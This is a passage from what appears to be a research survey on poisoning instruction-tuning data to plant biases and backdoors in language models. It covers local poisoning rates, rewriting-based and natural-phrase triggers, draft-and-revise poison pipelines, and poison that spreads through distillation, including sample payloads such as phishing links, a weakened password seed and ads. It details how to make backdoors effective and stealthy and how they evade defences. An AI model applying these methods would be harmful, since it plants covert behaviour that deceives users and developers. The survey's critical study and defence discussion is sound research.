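The comparison measures the effect of the choice of instructions. It cannot show whether fluent poison works better than handcrafted poison, because a language model wrote the answers in both sets of poisoned examples. The row with clean answers serves as a control and shows that the instructions have little effect without slanted answers. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to AutoPoison, which had to produce negative answers on one subject from training examples that were mostly about other subjects.

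### The local poisoning rate

Training moves the answers to an instruction towards the answers that the dataset pairs with similar instructions. What matters for Biden questions is therefore mainly the share of Biden examples that are poisoned, which is the local poisoning rate. Call it *e*. The best-fitting model is again a blend of clean and poisoned answers, now in the proportions found on that subject:

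$$M(r \mid x) = (1-e)\,C(r \mid x) + e\,O(r \mid x, p)$$

*C* is the probability distribution of clean answers, and *O* is that of the oracle's answers with the virtual prompt attached. If a share *b* of clean answers and a share *t* of the oracle's answers are negative, the victim model should give negative answers at a rate of (1 − *e*)*b* + *et*.

Only seven of Alpaca's 52,000 instructions mention Joe Biden, so an attacker who adds 520 poisoned examples about him controls 520 of the 527 examples on that subject. The local poisoning rate is then 98.7%, although the overall rate is only 1%. AutoPoison picks instructions at random, so its expected local rate is the same as its overall rate, 1%. If we set *b* and *t* to the oracle's rates of negative answers, 0.5% without the virtual prompt and 44% with it, the formula predicts 43.4% negative answers for virtual prompt injection and 0.9% for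 AutoPoison. Yan and colleagues measured 44.5% and 10.5%.

This idealised calculation assumes that the victim model fits its training data perfectly, that each subject is separate from the others, and that all questions on a subject are alike. It still helps explain why so few examples are enough. The local rate is already 79% with 26 poisoned examples and 88% with 52. For these two cases, the formula predicts 35% and 39% negative answers, and the measured rates are 26% and 40%. Going from 26 examples to 520 multiplies the overall rate by twenty but raises the local rate only from 79% to 99%, so the effect can grow only a little.

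A better test is to change the local rate while keeping the amount of poison fixed. Yan and colleagues did this by holding the poison at 0.5% of the data, about 260 examples, and mixing in clean examples about Biden. The predictions below use the same values of *b* and *t* and ignore the seven Biden examples already in Alpaca:

| Clean Biden examples added | Local rate | Predicted negative | Measured negative |
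|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 44.0% | 44.5% |
| 130 | 67% | 29.5% | 29.0% |
| 260 | 50% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| 390 | 40% | 17.9% | 14.5% |
| 520 | 33% | 15.0% | 13.0% |

The predictions are close, even though none of the numbers used to make them came from this experiment. Oddly, the 44.5% in the first row is identical to the result of the main experiment, which used twice as much poison. The effect may already have levelled off at the lower amount, or the number may have been copied from the main experiment.

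The formula does worse on the Python attack. As the local rate fell from 100% to 67%, 50%, 40% and 33%, the print statement appeared in 29.3%, 17.1%, 14.0%, 5.5% and 1.2% of answers. Based on the oracle's compliance rate of 95.7%, we would expect over three times the first figure. Even scaling down from 29.3% in proportion to the local rate gives 9.8% at a local rate of 33%, compared with the measured 1.2%. The statement may have been suppressed further if the model always picked the most probable next token.

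It also underestimates AutoPoison's effect on sentiment. It predicts about 5% negative answers for OpenAI, but the measured rate was 34.5%. This is probably because the oracle, told to be negative about OpenAI while answering an unrelated question, sometimes mentioned the company. The training data would then contain more hostile text about OpenAI than we would expect from counting the instructions.

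*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) measured poison relative to its target group before chat models existed. It added mislabelled examples to the training data for image, text and income classifiers, setting the number in proportion to the clean examples in one subgroup. In one image experiment, the error rate in the five worst-hit subgroups rose by an average of 29.4 percentage points with one poisoned example for every two clean ones, and by 61.6 points with equal numbers. Doubling the poison again added only about one point. A classifier gives one answer per image, so that answer can switch abruptly once there are as many poisoned examples as clean ones, whereas a language model's mix of answers can change more gradually.

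Jagielski and colleagues also proved that if a classifier decides separately for each subgroup, at least one subgroup can always be attacked with few poisoned examples. If *n* training examples fall into *k* subgroups, at least one subgroup has no more than *n*/*k* examples. By adding at most that many poisoned examples, an attacker has a better than even chance of changing what the classifier learns. In practice, some subgroups were hard to attack, and accuracy did not fall to zero on any subgroup, even with twice as many poisoned examples as clean ones.

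If the local rate is what matters, clean data on other subjects should offer little protection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) supports this with a different attack, which taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer harmful questions when they contained a trigger. The success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made very little difference. No clean example contained the trigger, so the local rate was 100% however much clean data was used.

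A developer can lower the share of poisoned examples on a subject by adding clean ones, but has to know which subject to cover. Yan and colleagues think this is feasible for popular programming languages, but that covering every controversial topic would be much harder.

### Why other subjects stay mostly unaffected

The formula treats subjects as separate, but a model uses the same weights for all of them, so hostility to Biden could spread to other politicians. Yan and colleagues checked for this spillover by testing nine contrast subjects for each target. After the Biden attack, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36%. The largest rise was for DeepMind, from 6.2% to 11.5%, after the attack on OpenAI. The rate for every other contrast subject changed by less than three percentage points. After the Python attack, the print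 statement appeared in 3% of answers to Java questions.

More recent models also keep a planted behaviour within one task. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained 12 open models on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10 poisoned ones. In the main experiment, the poisoned examples were poems that mentioned a chosen year, animal, place or person. On average, the trained models then mentioned the chosen item in 38.8% of new poems and 0.47% of answers on other tasks. The rate on other tasks did not exceed 6.6% in any setting. The averages for other tasks cover 50 tasks of many kinds, so they measure spread to the tasks most similar to poem-writing less well than a set of contrast subjects would.

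The training data contained no clean poems, so the local rate was 100%, and a perfectly fitted model would have included the item almost every time. Ten examples were too few for that. Success also depended heavily on the training method, averaging 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and 4.7% when training changed all the weights. Sun and colleagues think full training dilutes the poison's signal, but they also used a learning rate ten times lower for it, which may account for some of the difference. Yan and colleagues changed all the weights in their main experiments, with 520 examples, and the attack worked.

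Clean examples on other subjects can help confine the behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the poisoned examples were 600 requests for the name of a bird, each marked with the user name Michael and answered with an obsolete name from an 1838 book. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B took on a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael. The researchers then added 20,000 bird requests from other users, answered with names still in use. The rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for everyone else. The LLM judge that counted these answers was lenient, but both conditions used the same judge.

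With the poisoned examples alone, the model cannot tell whether the old-fashioned answers go with birds or with Michael. The clean examples show that birds are not the reason. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, where *L* is the share of the trait that the trained model shows when it sees the trigger:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean requests resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, a dataset with 5,000 poisoned examples gives an *L* of 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. The model does not account for some of the observed results,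 including cases where a large amount of poison worked without any clean data.

The effect of clean examples depends on whether they contain the trigger. In the Biden experiment, clean data weakened the attack because balanced answers about Biden contradict the poison. Balanced answers about other politicians, however, help show that the hostility applies only to him. Yan and colleagues note that an attacker could add unbiased examples on related subjects to keep the planted behaviour from spreading to them. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, uses a similar method in one of its test attacks, pairing negative answers about a named person with neutral answers to matched prompts that don't concern that person.

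The Biden attack worked without added clean examples, and nobody has shown that adding them would strengthen it. In the bird experiment, general instruction data did not confine the behaviour, so the clean examples may need to be similar to the poisoned ones.

### Are larger models harder to steer?

Yan and colleagues found that model size had mixed effects. When training changed all the weights, negative steering worked about equally well on 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, but the Python attack was weaker on the larger one. They suggest that larger models may be better at ignoring an irrelevant line of code. LoRA let them test models of up to 65 billion parameters. Between the smallest and largest models, the share of negative answers rose from 33% to 40.5% for Biden and from 16% to 28% for abortion.

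Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested the effect of model size more widely, using 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Claude 3 wrote the poison, hostile answers about Biden in the style of a Fox News personality, which made up at most 2% of 5,000 training examples. Larger models generally learned more of the bias, but the trend was statistically significant only from the fourth pass through the data, and among the Gemma 2 models the larger ones learned less. Bowen and colleagues also trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the same kind of data, and both came close to the maximum bias score. Sun and colleagues, whose models had 2 to 32 billion parameters, found no consistent relationship between size and success.

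## What changes when the model rewrites the instruction too?

AutoPoison leaves the user's instruction unchanged, and virtual prompt injection uses new instructions whose subject is the trigger. An attacker can also have a language model rewrite the input to add a narrower trigger, such as a writing style or a common phrase. Ordinary language looks less suspicious than a rare string such as "cf", but it can be harder for the victim model to learn as a trigger, and it may appear by chance.

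Researchers first tried this on text classifiers. In these studies, the attacker poisons the training data, then submits text containing the trigger so that the classifier mislabels it. For example, someone who posts abuse might want a moderation filter to pass it as harmless.

### Rewriting as the trigger

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced BGMAttack in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*. The trigger is that a generative model has rewritten the text. They had ChatGPT paraphrase some of the training texts without changing the sentiment, then gave the paraphrases the wrong label, so that a product complaint, for example, was labeled "positive". Models use words in slightly different proportions than people do, and the classifier learns to associate those differences with the false label. To trigger that label, the attacker has ChatGPT rewrite a new text.

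*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) used an early version of this idea, replacing the second half of each poisoned text with sentences from an earlier language model. Those sentences repeated phrases more often than human writing did, which may have helped the classifier recognise them.

In the published version of *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what the rewriting contributes. Changing the labels without rewriting the texts made the classifier less accurate on clean texts. When they also rewrote the texts, accuracy largely held up, which suggests that the classifier treated the rewritten texts as a separate kind of input.

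The 2023 experiments used four sets of reviews and one set of news articles, with about 15% of the training data poisoned. The main victim was BERT, a small language model often used for classification. These are averages over the five datasets:

| Trigger | Attack success | Perplexity | Grammar errors | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | – | 92.4 | 5.9 | – |
| Rare words | 100.0% | 185.3 | 15.7 | 0.94 |
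| Fixed sentence | 99.8% | 111.5 | 13.2 | 0.92 |
| Unusual sentence structure | 68.3% | 147.6 | 5.4 | 0.72 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 94.9% | 141.5 | 3.9 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT rewriting | 97.3% | 37.6 | 1.2 | 0.78 |

The two crudest triggers were the most successful, so the case for BGMAttack depends on its stealth. The paper's abstract mentions three "human cognition assessments", but the body reports only the three automatic measures in the table and the researchers' own reading of a few examples. They acknowledge that the attack still needs independent human evaluation. The 2024 version describes four of these assessments, all of them automatic. One used ChatGPT to check whether its own rewrites had preserved the sentiment, and about 86% passed.

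Low perplexity is also a poor guide to whether a text seems natural. One reviewer complained that a ring "Turned my finger green!!!!!!", which ChatGPT rewrote as "my digit acquired a green hue!" Anyone checking the data might find the wording odd, and would notice that the complaint was labeled positive.

The attack was weakest on SST-2, a set of film reviews that are each about a sentence long. It succeeded 90.2% of the time there, but accuracy on clean reviews fell from 91.9% to 86.4%, which a developer might notice. Three more passes through clean training data cut the success rate to 56.1%, while the rare-word trigger still worked every time. On the three sets of longer reviews, BGMAttack succeeded more than 99% of the time before this extra training and at least 88% of the time after it. It could also work with much less poisoned data, succeeding 92% of the time when 1% of the Amazon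 training data was poisoned.

Fluency did help against the ONION filter, which deletes words that raise perplexity. In the 2024 tests, ONION reduced the rare-word attack's success rate to about 25% on three of four datasets, while BGMAttack's stayed at 83% or higher on all four. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, flagged about 25% of the rewritten texts and 8% of the human-written ones.

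### A chosen style, with correct labels

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes LLMBkd, an attack that doesn't use wrong labels. GPT-3.5 rewrites training texts in a style the attacker chooses and makes the content match the target label. If the target is "positive", the attacker adds correctly labelled positive reviews to the training set, written in, say, the style of the Bible. Clean reviews almost never sound like that, so the classifier can learn the style as a shortcut to "positive". The attacker then submits a negative review in the same style, such as "Lo, the routine, a mere diversion, lacking in substance", to get it classified as positive.

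A classifier is less likely to learn the shortcut if the content already makes the label obvious. You et al. therefore trained a classifier on clean data and kept only the poisoned texts it rated least likely to have the target label. Wan et al. used a similar score to choose their poisoned examples. The attacker needs to know the victim model's type but not its weights.

They tested the attack on SST-2, on abusive tweets (HSOL), on machine-written hate speech (ToxiGen) and on news articles (AG News). The victim was RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Without selection, 69 poisoned film reviews, or 1% of the data, gave a success rate of 92.0% for biblical style. An older attack that used a specially trained style-transfer model managed 19.1% with the same style. Selection helped the older attacks too, as these success rates at 1% poison show:

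| Trigger | SST-2 | HSOL | ToxiGen | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 9.0% | 6.8% | 27.6% | 77.2% |
| Fixed phrase | 86.1% | 99.3% | 89.8% | 100.0% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 51.8% | 93.6% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Biblical style, older model | 45.0% | 40.0% | 79.1% | 80.4% |
| Biblical style, GPT-3.5 | 96.7% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Sports commentator, GPT-3.5 | 97.5% | 95.8% | 91.9% | 99.4% |
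| No particular style, GPT-3.5 | 39.7% | 85.4% | 50.3% | 96.1% |

LLMBkd clearly outperformed the other attacks only on film reviews. On the other datasets, a fixed phrase or an unusual sentence structure worked about as well, though the restructured news articles were often close to nonsense. LLMBkd was more consistent across victim models. With biblical style, it succeeded at least 96% of the time on RoBERTa and two other models, while the fixed phrase's success rate on HSOL fell from 99.3% to 22.5% when the victim was XLNet.

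The HSOL figures may overstate the effect of poisoning. Most abuse in that dataset contains obvious profanity. You et al. note that a classifier trained on few examples of subtler abuse could misclassify a rewrite that hides the profanity. An unpoisoned classifier might therefore miss some of the same texts.

The method in the last row of the table is the closest to BGMAttack, since GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts without imitating anyone. It worked poorly on ToxiGen, which You and colleagues attribute to GPT-3 having written the clean texts in its own default style. This matters for chat models because much of their instruction data is already machine-written. Rewriting the poisoned examples with a model would do little to set them apart, so the attacker would need a more distinctive trigger.

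Automatic measures showed that most of the rewritten texts had lower perplexity and fewer grammar errors than the originals, but the rewrites were much less similar to the originals than texts with a rare string inserted. On SST-2, biblical rewrites scored 0.19 for similarity, compared with 0.93 for the texts with inserted strings. Five graduate students then labelled the sentiment of 600 original and rewritten reviews. Their majority label matched the intended one for 98 of 100 biblical rewrites by GPT-3.5 and 78 of 100 by the older model. This confirms that most of the labels were correct, but nobody asked the students whether the texts looked suspicious, and a film review in biblical style surely would look suspicious. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* had people assess how noticeable such triggers are. It found that finer-grained traits of style, some taken from existing attacks,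 were often both more effective and more subtle.

You and colleagues also ran LLMBkd against five existing defences, using selected examples at a poisoning rate of 1%. For biblical style, the results were as follows:

- On HSOL and ToxiGen, none of the five brought the success rate below 98%.
- On SST-2, two of them reduced it from 97% to about 56%. One looks for words with unusual influence on the classifier, and the other removes training texts whose internal representations are outliers.
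- On AG News, the outlier method reduced it to 17.6%, and the others had almost no effect.

The fixed phrase also kept a success rate of at least 76% against all five defences, so poison did not have to be written by a model to get past them. Correct labels probably helped in both cases, since many defences flag texts that don't match their labels.

Their own defence, REACT, worked better in most cases. The developer must first identify the trigger style, just as adding balanced answers about Joe Biden requires knowing which topic to balance. REACT then adds texts in that style with other labels and retrains the classifier. With eight such texts for every ten poisoned ones, the attack's success rate with biblical style fell to 50.7% on SST-2, 4.8% on HSOL, 25.8% on ToxiGen and 37.7% on AG News. The local poisoning rate, which here is the poisoned share of biblical texts, falls from nearly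 100% to about 56%.

### From a style to a phrase that users type

In the classifier attacks, the attacker writes the text that contains the trigger. But to influence a chat model's answers to ordinary users, an attacker needs a trigger that those users will type themselves. A mention of fast food suits this purpose better than biblical English, which few users write in.

A different group, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), automated the search for such phrases in *AutoBackdoor*. Their system uses an agent, meaning here a language model that works through a sequence of steps and acts on its own earlier output. The attacker supplies a subject and the content to plant, and the agent goes through three stages:

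1. It proposes a short phrase that would be natural in requests on that subject. This becomes the trigger.
2. It writes instructions containing the phrase, along with responses that include the planted content. It then reviews each pair and keeps, revises or discards it, with at most three rounds of revision.
3. It starts the training run and chooses settings such as the number of passes through the data.

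The third stage requires more access than a data contributor has. The first two stages don't, so their output could be added to a public dataset like any other poisoned data. To attack GPT-4o, the researchers themselves uploaded the finished data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

In the first test scenario, biased recommendation, the victim model was meant to name McDonald's when a request contained the trigger "fast food". Li and colleagues mixed 10 to 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones from Alpaca. With 200 poisoned examples, Llama-3.1-8B named McDonald's in about 96% of its answers to test requests containing the trigger, roughly the same rate as with handcrafted triggers.

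However, some of these mentions would have occurred anyway, because McDonald's is an obvious answer to a question about fast food. The unpoisoned model named it 33% of the time. Li and colleagues also tested four other pairs, including "electric car" with Tesla and "coffee shop" with Starbucks. Across all five, the unpoisoned rates were 26% to 36% and the poisoned rates 92% to 97%, so the attack added about 57 to 69 percentage points. A little-known brand would have made a cleaner test, because almost every mention would then be due to the poison.

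In the second scenario, false facts, the model was to treat McDonald's as a leading AI company whenever a request mentioned AI companies. When asked about the economic impact of such companies, a poisoned model credited McDonald's with driving global innovation. With 100 poisoned examples, the attack worked 95% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 100% on Mistral-7B and 44% on Qwen2.5-7B. The claim about McDonald's is useful for measurement because a clean model is unlikely to make it, but few users would believe it, so a real attacker would presumably choose something more plausible.

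### The peer-review test

In the third scenario, the victim model reviewed scientific papers, and the attack aimed to make it recommend a "strong accept" whenever the trigger appeared in the paper. Li and colleagues collected 2,247 papers and reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. One trigger was a sentence calling the study an important milestone in its field, and the other was a longer passage of similar praise.

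The attack was much less effective here. When the model trained on clean and poisoned reviews together, the success rate stayed below 23% even when half the data was poisoned. It did better when the model first learned to review papers from clean data and then trained on poisoned data:

| Share of second-stage data poisoned | Success with the one-sentence trigger |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 30% | 21% |
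| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 56% |

An outsider could hardly supply half of a developer's training data. Three more passes over new clean reviews reduced the success rate to zero in every case.

Li and colleagues suggest that a short trigger has less influence in a long paper. This is plausible, but the longer passage did no better, reaching 51% at best. They also limited training to one million tokens, or about 100 papers if each is 10,000 tokens long, so the model may have seen too few examples to learn the trigger. Authors also often praise their own work, so clean papers paired with ordinary reviews may have contained similar sentences. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

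The researchers argue that the clean training worked because reviewing is difficult, and the model dropped the planted behaviour as it relearned the task. The choice of clean data may also matter. In the other two scenarios, they trained the poisoned Llama model on 200 clean examples from a general instruction dataset, and the attack still worked about 70% of the time. General examples rarely concern fast food or AI companies, whereas every clean review contradicts the rule that papers with the trigger deserve a strong accept, or at least trains the model on the same task.

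### When a natural trigger fires by accident

*Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) uses the term "false triggering" for a planted behaviour that is set off by a common word in a clean input. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. A restaurant chain would want to reach everyone who types "fast food", but if the planted behaviour leaks private data, each accidental activation gives the developer another chance to discover it.

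*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of how often ordinary words set off a backdoor by accident. It planted a data-theft backdoor in models that use software tools and tested triggers on 5,000 general requests from Alpaca. One-word triggers fired by accident on 0.8% to 1.2% of requests, depending on the model, and two-word combinations on 0.2% to 0.3%. The intended trigger still worked more than 94% of the time. Even a 0.3% rate would mean 3,000 accidental activations a day in a service that handles a million requests a day.

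Those requests covered many subjects, so most would have had little to do with the trigger. A harder test would use requests on the same subject as the trigger but without the exact phrase, and *AutoBackdoor* does not include one. Li and colleagues showed that their poisoned models still answered general questions well, but they did not show what happened when someone asked about burger restaurants or quick dinners. The models may have learned to respond only to the exact phrase, or to the whole subject.

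When the trigger is a way of writing, text that doesn't match it exactly can also set off the attack, as a test of BGMAttack shows. Li, Yang and colleagues poisoned SST-2 with texts that ChatGPT had rewritten in the role of a language expert, then tested the classifier on texts it had rewritten in the role of a child. The attack worked on 31% of them, and on 52% when the roles were reversed, compared with 87% to 90% when the prompts matched. The researchers present this gap as evidence that different prompts can serve as different triggers. The results also suggest that people who use ChatGPT to tidy up their reviews could set off the attack without knowing it. Some of the errors were unrelated to the trigger, as the classifier poisoned with expert rewrites also mislabelled 14% of clean texts.

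Attackers can make a trigger less likely to fire by accident by choosing rarer words. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), which covers an attack whose trigger appears in the model's own answers, measured how often candidate words occur in ordinary chat data. "Petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, was very rare but hard to bring up naturally. The paper preferred "dormant", which fits conversations about volcanoes, bank accounts and biology. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* instead allows common words but requires a particular combination of them, and uses extra training examples to teach the model not to react to one word alone.

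### Why a natural trigger can be harder to learn

*BadChain* (2024), which plants triggers in a model's prompt instead of its training data, argues that a trigger should be as unrelated to its context as possible, because the model can then link it to the planted behaviour more easily. This could also apply to training, because a made-up string appears only in poisoned examples, whereas a common phrase may also appear in clean ones, which lowers its local poisoning rate.

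The model also has to learn which part of the request matters, and clean examples can help, as the ordinary bird requests did for Clarke and colleagues. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) uses a language model to create triggered and clean prompts that can be compared in this way. Claude Opus 4.6 suggests synonyms for words in the background description of a task, and a model checks that swapping them leaves the meaning and the correct answer unchanged. The triggered and clean prompts differ only in those words, so only those words can explain the difference in the responses.

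LLMBkd offers some evidence that a less distinctive trigger is harder to learn. Without selection, poisoning 1% of the training data with tweet-style text succeeded 26.1% of the time on SST-2, compared with 92.0% for biblical style. The difference was much smaller for AutoBackdoor. Its natural phrases mostly worked about as often as handcrafted triggers once there were 200 poisoned examples. But those were a sixth of the training data, and few of the 1,000 clean Alpaca examples are likely to have mentioned fast food. In a larger dataset, more clean examples would contain the phrase.

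## What do pipelines that draft and revise poisoned responses achieve?

In AutoPoison, the oracle model answers each instruction once, and the attacker keeps the answer even if the planted content fits awkwardly. An attacker can instead have a second model criticise each draft and the first model rewrite it. Two studies, which share two authors, used such pipelines to plant behaviours with as few as 10 to 25 examples. Neither tested whether the rewriting made the attack more effective.

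### Drafting, scoring and revising

The pipeline uses two language models, a generator and a scorer. For each instruction the attacker wants to poison:

1. The generator writes a response that does the task and includes the planted content.
2. The scorer rates how noticeable the planted content is and explains its rating.
3. The generator receives the rating and explanation, and rewrites the response without dropping the planted content.
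4. After several rounds of scoring and rewriting, the attacker stores the original instruction with the chosen version.

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, modeled their pipeline on generative adversarial networks, where one network learns to produce imitations and another learns to detect them. Their pipeline trains neither model and only adds the critic's feedback to the generator's next prompt. They used two open models, Gemma2-27B to write the responses and Qwen2-14B to score each one from 1 (neutral) to 10 (extremely biased).

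On 75 instructions, responses written in a single attempt had an average bias score of 2.8, and ten rounds of revision lowered it to 1.6. Both scores fall in the range that the scorer's instructions define as minimal bias. Those instructions mainly list political, racial, religious and similar biases, so the scorer is lenient towards advertising. In one example, a summary of a customer's complaint ends by praising a photo service's storage, editing tools and sharing options, and the scorer gave it a 2. A person checking the data could easily notice that advertisement.

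Some improvement was also to be expected, since the generator was rewriting to satisfy a similar scorer. Chaudhari and colleagues did not train a model on the single-attempt responses, so the comparison is not evidence that the revised responses work better as poison.

In the PoisonForge experiments by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote up to three versions of a response, and Gemma-2-9B scored how naturally a chosen item fitted into each. The researchers kept the most natural version that had the right length and number of mentions. In half of the settings, though, the item appeared in capitals, such as "GUATEMALA" in a poem, which would stand out however well the rest of the line was written.

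A scorer can also select finished examples without asking for revisions. In *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (AAAI 2025), He, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the writing model to produce harmful answers, and a second model picked the responses that best matched their instructions. The trigger was a request about the form of the answer, such as asking for a short one. With this trigger, GPT-3.5-turbo complied with 57.5% of harmful requests at a poisoning rate of 1% and 94.3% at 10%. Fine-tuning the writing model is useful for content that an ordinary oracle would refuse to write, but an advertiser would rarely need to do it.

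### Advertising from 25 examples

In their main experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues promoted Gibble, a fictitious company with a shop and various online services. They trained Gemma2-9B on 10,000 examples, 500 from each of 20 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions. The attacker contributed 25 product review summaries that also advertised Gibble, a poisoning rate of 0.25%.

The trained model advertised Gibble in an average of 69.4% of new review summaries over three runs. It never did so on other tasks, even closely related ones such as summarising film reviews or judging whether a product review was positive. Its accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions stayed about the same.

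The researchers then trained a second model on the first one's answers. This practice, called distillation, is a common way to make a small, cheap model (the student) behave more like a larger one (the teacher). The student, Gemma2-2B, trained on 5,000 of the teacher's answers, 500 on each of ten tasks that included review summaries. It then advertised Gibble in 76.9% of new summaries. When a customer complained about a glass that had broken and cut their feet, the student suggested looking for an alternative on Gibble Shopping.

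Distillation multiplies the attacker's examples. If 69.4% of the 500 summaries the teacher writes for the student contain advertisements, the student trains on about 347 poisoned examples, nearly 14 times as many as the attacker supplied. These examples make up about 7% of the student's training data, and the attacker needs no access to that data.

The rise from 69.4% to 76.9% is similar in size to the variation between runs, which was 9.8 percentage points for the teacher and 7.2 for the student. But students also had higher rates than their teachers with other pairs of models. A Gemma teacher at 55.6% produced a Qwen student at 74.6%, and a Qwen teacher at 93.2% produced students at 95.6% and 97.2%.

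A perfectly fitted student should match the teacher's rate, not exceed it. The main experiments always picked the most probable next token, which could turn a majority behaviour into a nearly universal one. But this can only partly explain the gap, because the student's rate was still 5 to 8 points higher than the teacher's with two methods that picked tokens more randomly.

### From one task to many

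In a second version of the attack, Chaudhari and colleagues tried to spread the advertising as widely as possible. They used 50 poisoned examples drawn from all ten of the student's tasks and got these results:

| Answers that advertised Gibble | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| The student's ten training tasks | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Tasks that neither model trained on | 5.6% | 33.4% |

One training task was to find two numbers in a list that add up to 53. The student answered 20 and 33, then recommended Gibble Sheets for tracking data.

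The large difference on unseen tasks probably comes from differences in the models' training data. The teacher had 10,000 clean examples from 20 other tasks, which taught it that most requests don't call for an advertisement. The student had no clean tasks to learn from. About 69% of its training answers on every task contained an advertisement, so the simplest pattern to learn was to advertise almost everywhere. The bird experiment by Clarke and colleagues fits this explanation, since its clean examples helped confine the planted behaviour.

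The paper's headline result is that the student's rate on unseen tasks was up to 29 times the teacher's. In the pair that produced this figure, the teacher's rate was only 1.6%. The students' rates varied much less, from about 32% to 51% across the models and starting points tested at this poisoning rate. With a poisoning rate of 0.75%, the main student reached 43.5%.

This version also assumes that the attacker can draw sample questions from the same pool that the student's developer will use. For the single-task attack, sample questions on the target task are enough.

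### Links, stories and code

Chaudhari and colleagues also tested the method on five behaviours other than advertising, with Gemma2-9B as the teacher and Qwen2-7B as the student. Clean models showed these behaviours in at most 0.3% of answers.

| Planted behaviour | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing link in review summaries | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| Children's poems set in the United States | 76.0% | 89.0% |
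| Meat dish suggested in summaries of food reviews | 46.8% | 72.4% |
| Restricted random seed in password code | 75.8% | 88.5% |
| Unverified library in web-scraping code | 58.0% | 77.0% |

The poems and meat dishes stand in for political propaganda, which the researchers' organisations did not allow them to test. The examples share no fixed phrase, so a filter that searches for one brand name or link would not find them. One poisoned model wrote a poem about a flower in a shower in Hawaii, and another paired a baby's organic snacks with chicken nuggets.

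As printed in the paper, the line planted in the password experiment would not weaken passwords. It is supposed to make them easy to guess by limiting the random number generator to 1,000 possible starting points, but it assigns a number to the name of Python's seeding function instead of calling the function. The experiment measured whether the model reproduced the line, which it did reliably.

### When distillation leaves the poison behind

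A student can learn the advertising because its training questions include the kind that make the teacher advertise. Without such questions, it has less to learn from. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as a made-up word or a five-digit number. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. The researchers then had the teachers answer 3,000 ordinary questions or write sequences of numbers, and trained students on that text.

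The students refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, compared with 2.2% for the same models before distillation. The teacher behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so its answers contain little or no trace of the planted rule. One trigger consisted of common words that appeared in the training questions, but even then no student trained on text refused more than 3% of the time.

The outcome changed with logit distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's chosen words and also tries to match its probabilities for many possible tokens at each position. These students refused 20.5% of triggered requests on average, and one refused 85.5% with the common-word trigger. Probabilities can apparently carry traces of a behaviour that never appears in the text. Most of these results come from a single training run, and each student came from the same model family as its teacher.

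Logit distillation made much less difference when the text already contained the planted behaviour. In Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments, it raised the student's rate of advertising on the target task by 4.2 percentage points, while the rate on unseen tasks fell from 36.6% to 32.8%.

These results also matter to developers who replace a public dataset's responses with another model's answers, as the Nemotron team did. If that model is poisoned, its answers can contain the planted behaviour wherever the dataset's questions trigger it. A model trained on those answers would probably pick up a slant on a popular subject, but probably not a behaviour tied to a rare phrase.

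### Ten examples and twelve models

Sun and colleagues varied the attack more systematically. In their main experiment, each of the 12 models made six passes through 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned poems, which differed in three respects:

- The item was a year, an animal, a place or a person.
- The poems either repeated one fixed item (1997, birds, Guatemala or Michael Jackson) or used any item of that kind, such as any Central American country.
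- Each poem mentioned the item once or five times.

This gives 16 combinations. The mean success rate across all of them was 38.8%, but that includes some that an attacker would have no reason to choose. Every model except Mistral-7B exceeded 70% in its most vulnerable combination, and Mistral-7B reached 57.1%. The highest rate was 91.5%, for Qwen-3-8B with poems that mentioned any year five times.

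Some of this success may not be due to poisoning. The researchers report that clean models never mentioned the items on other tasks, but they give no such baseline for poems. Clean models might mention birds in poems anyway, though they would probably rarely mention the year 1997.

### What made the poison work

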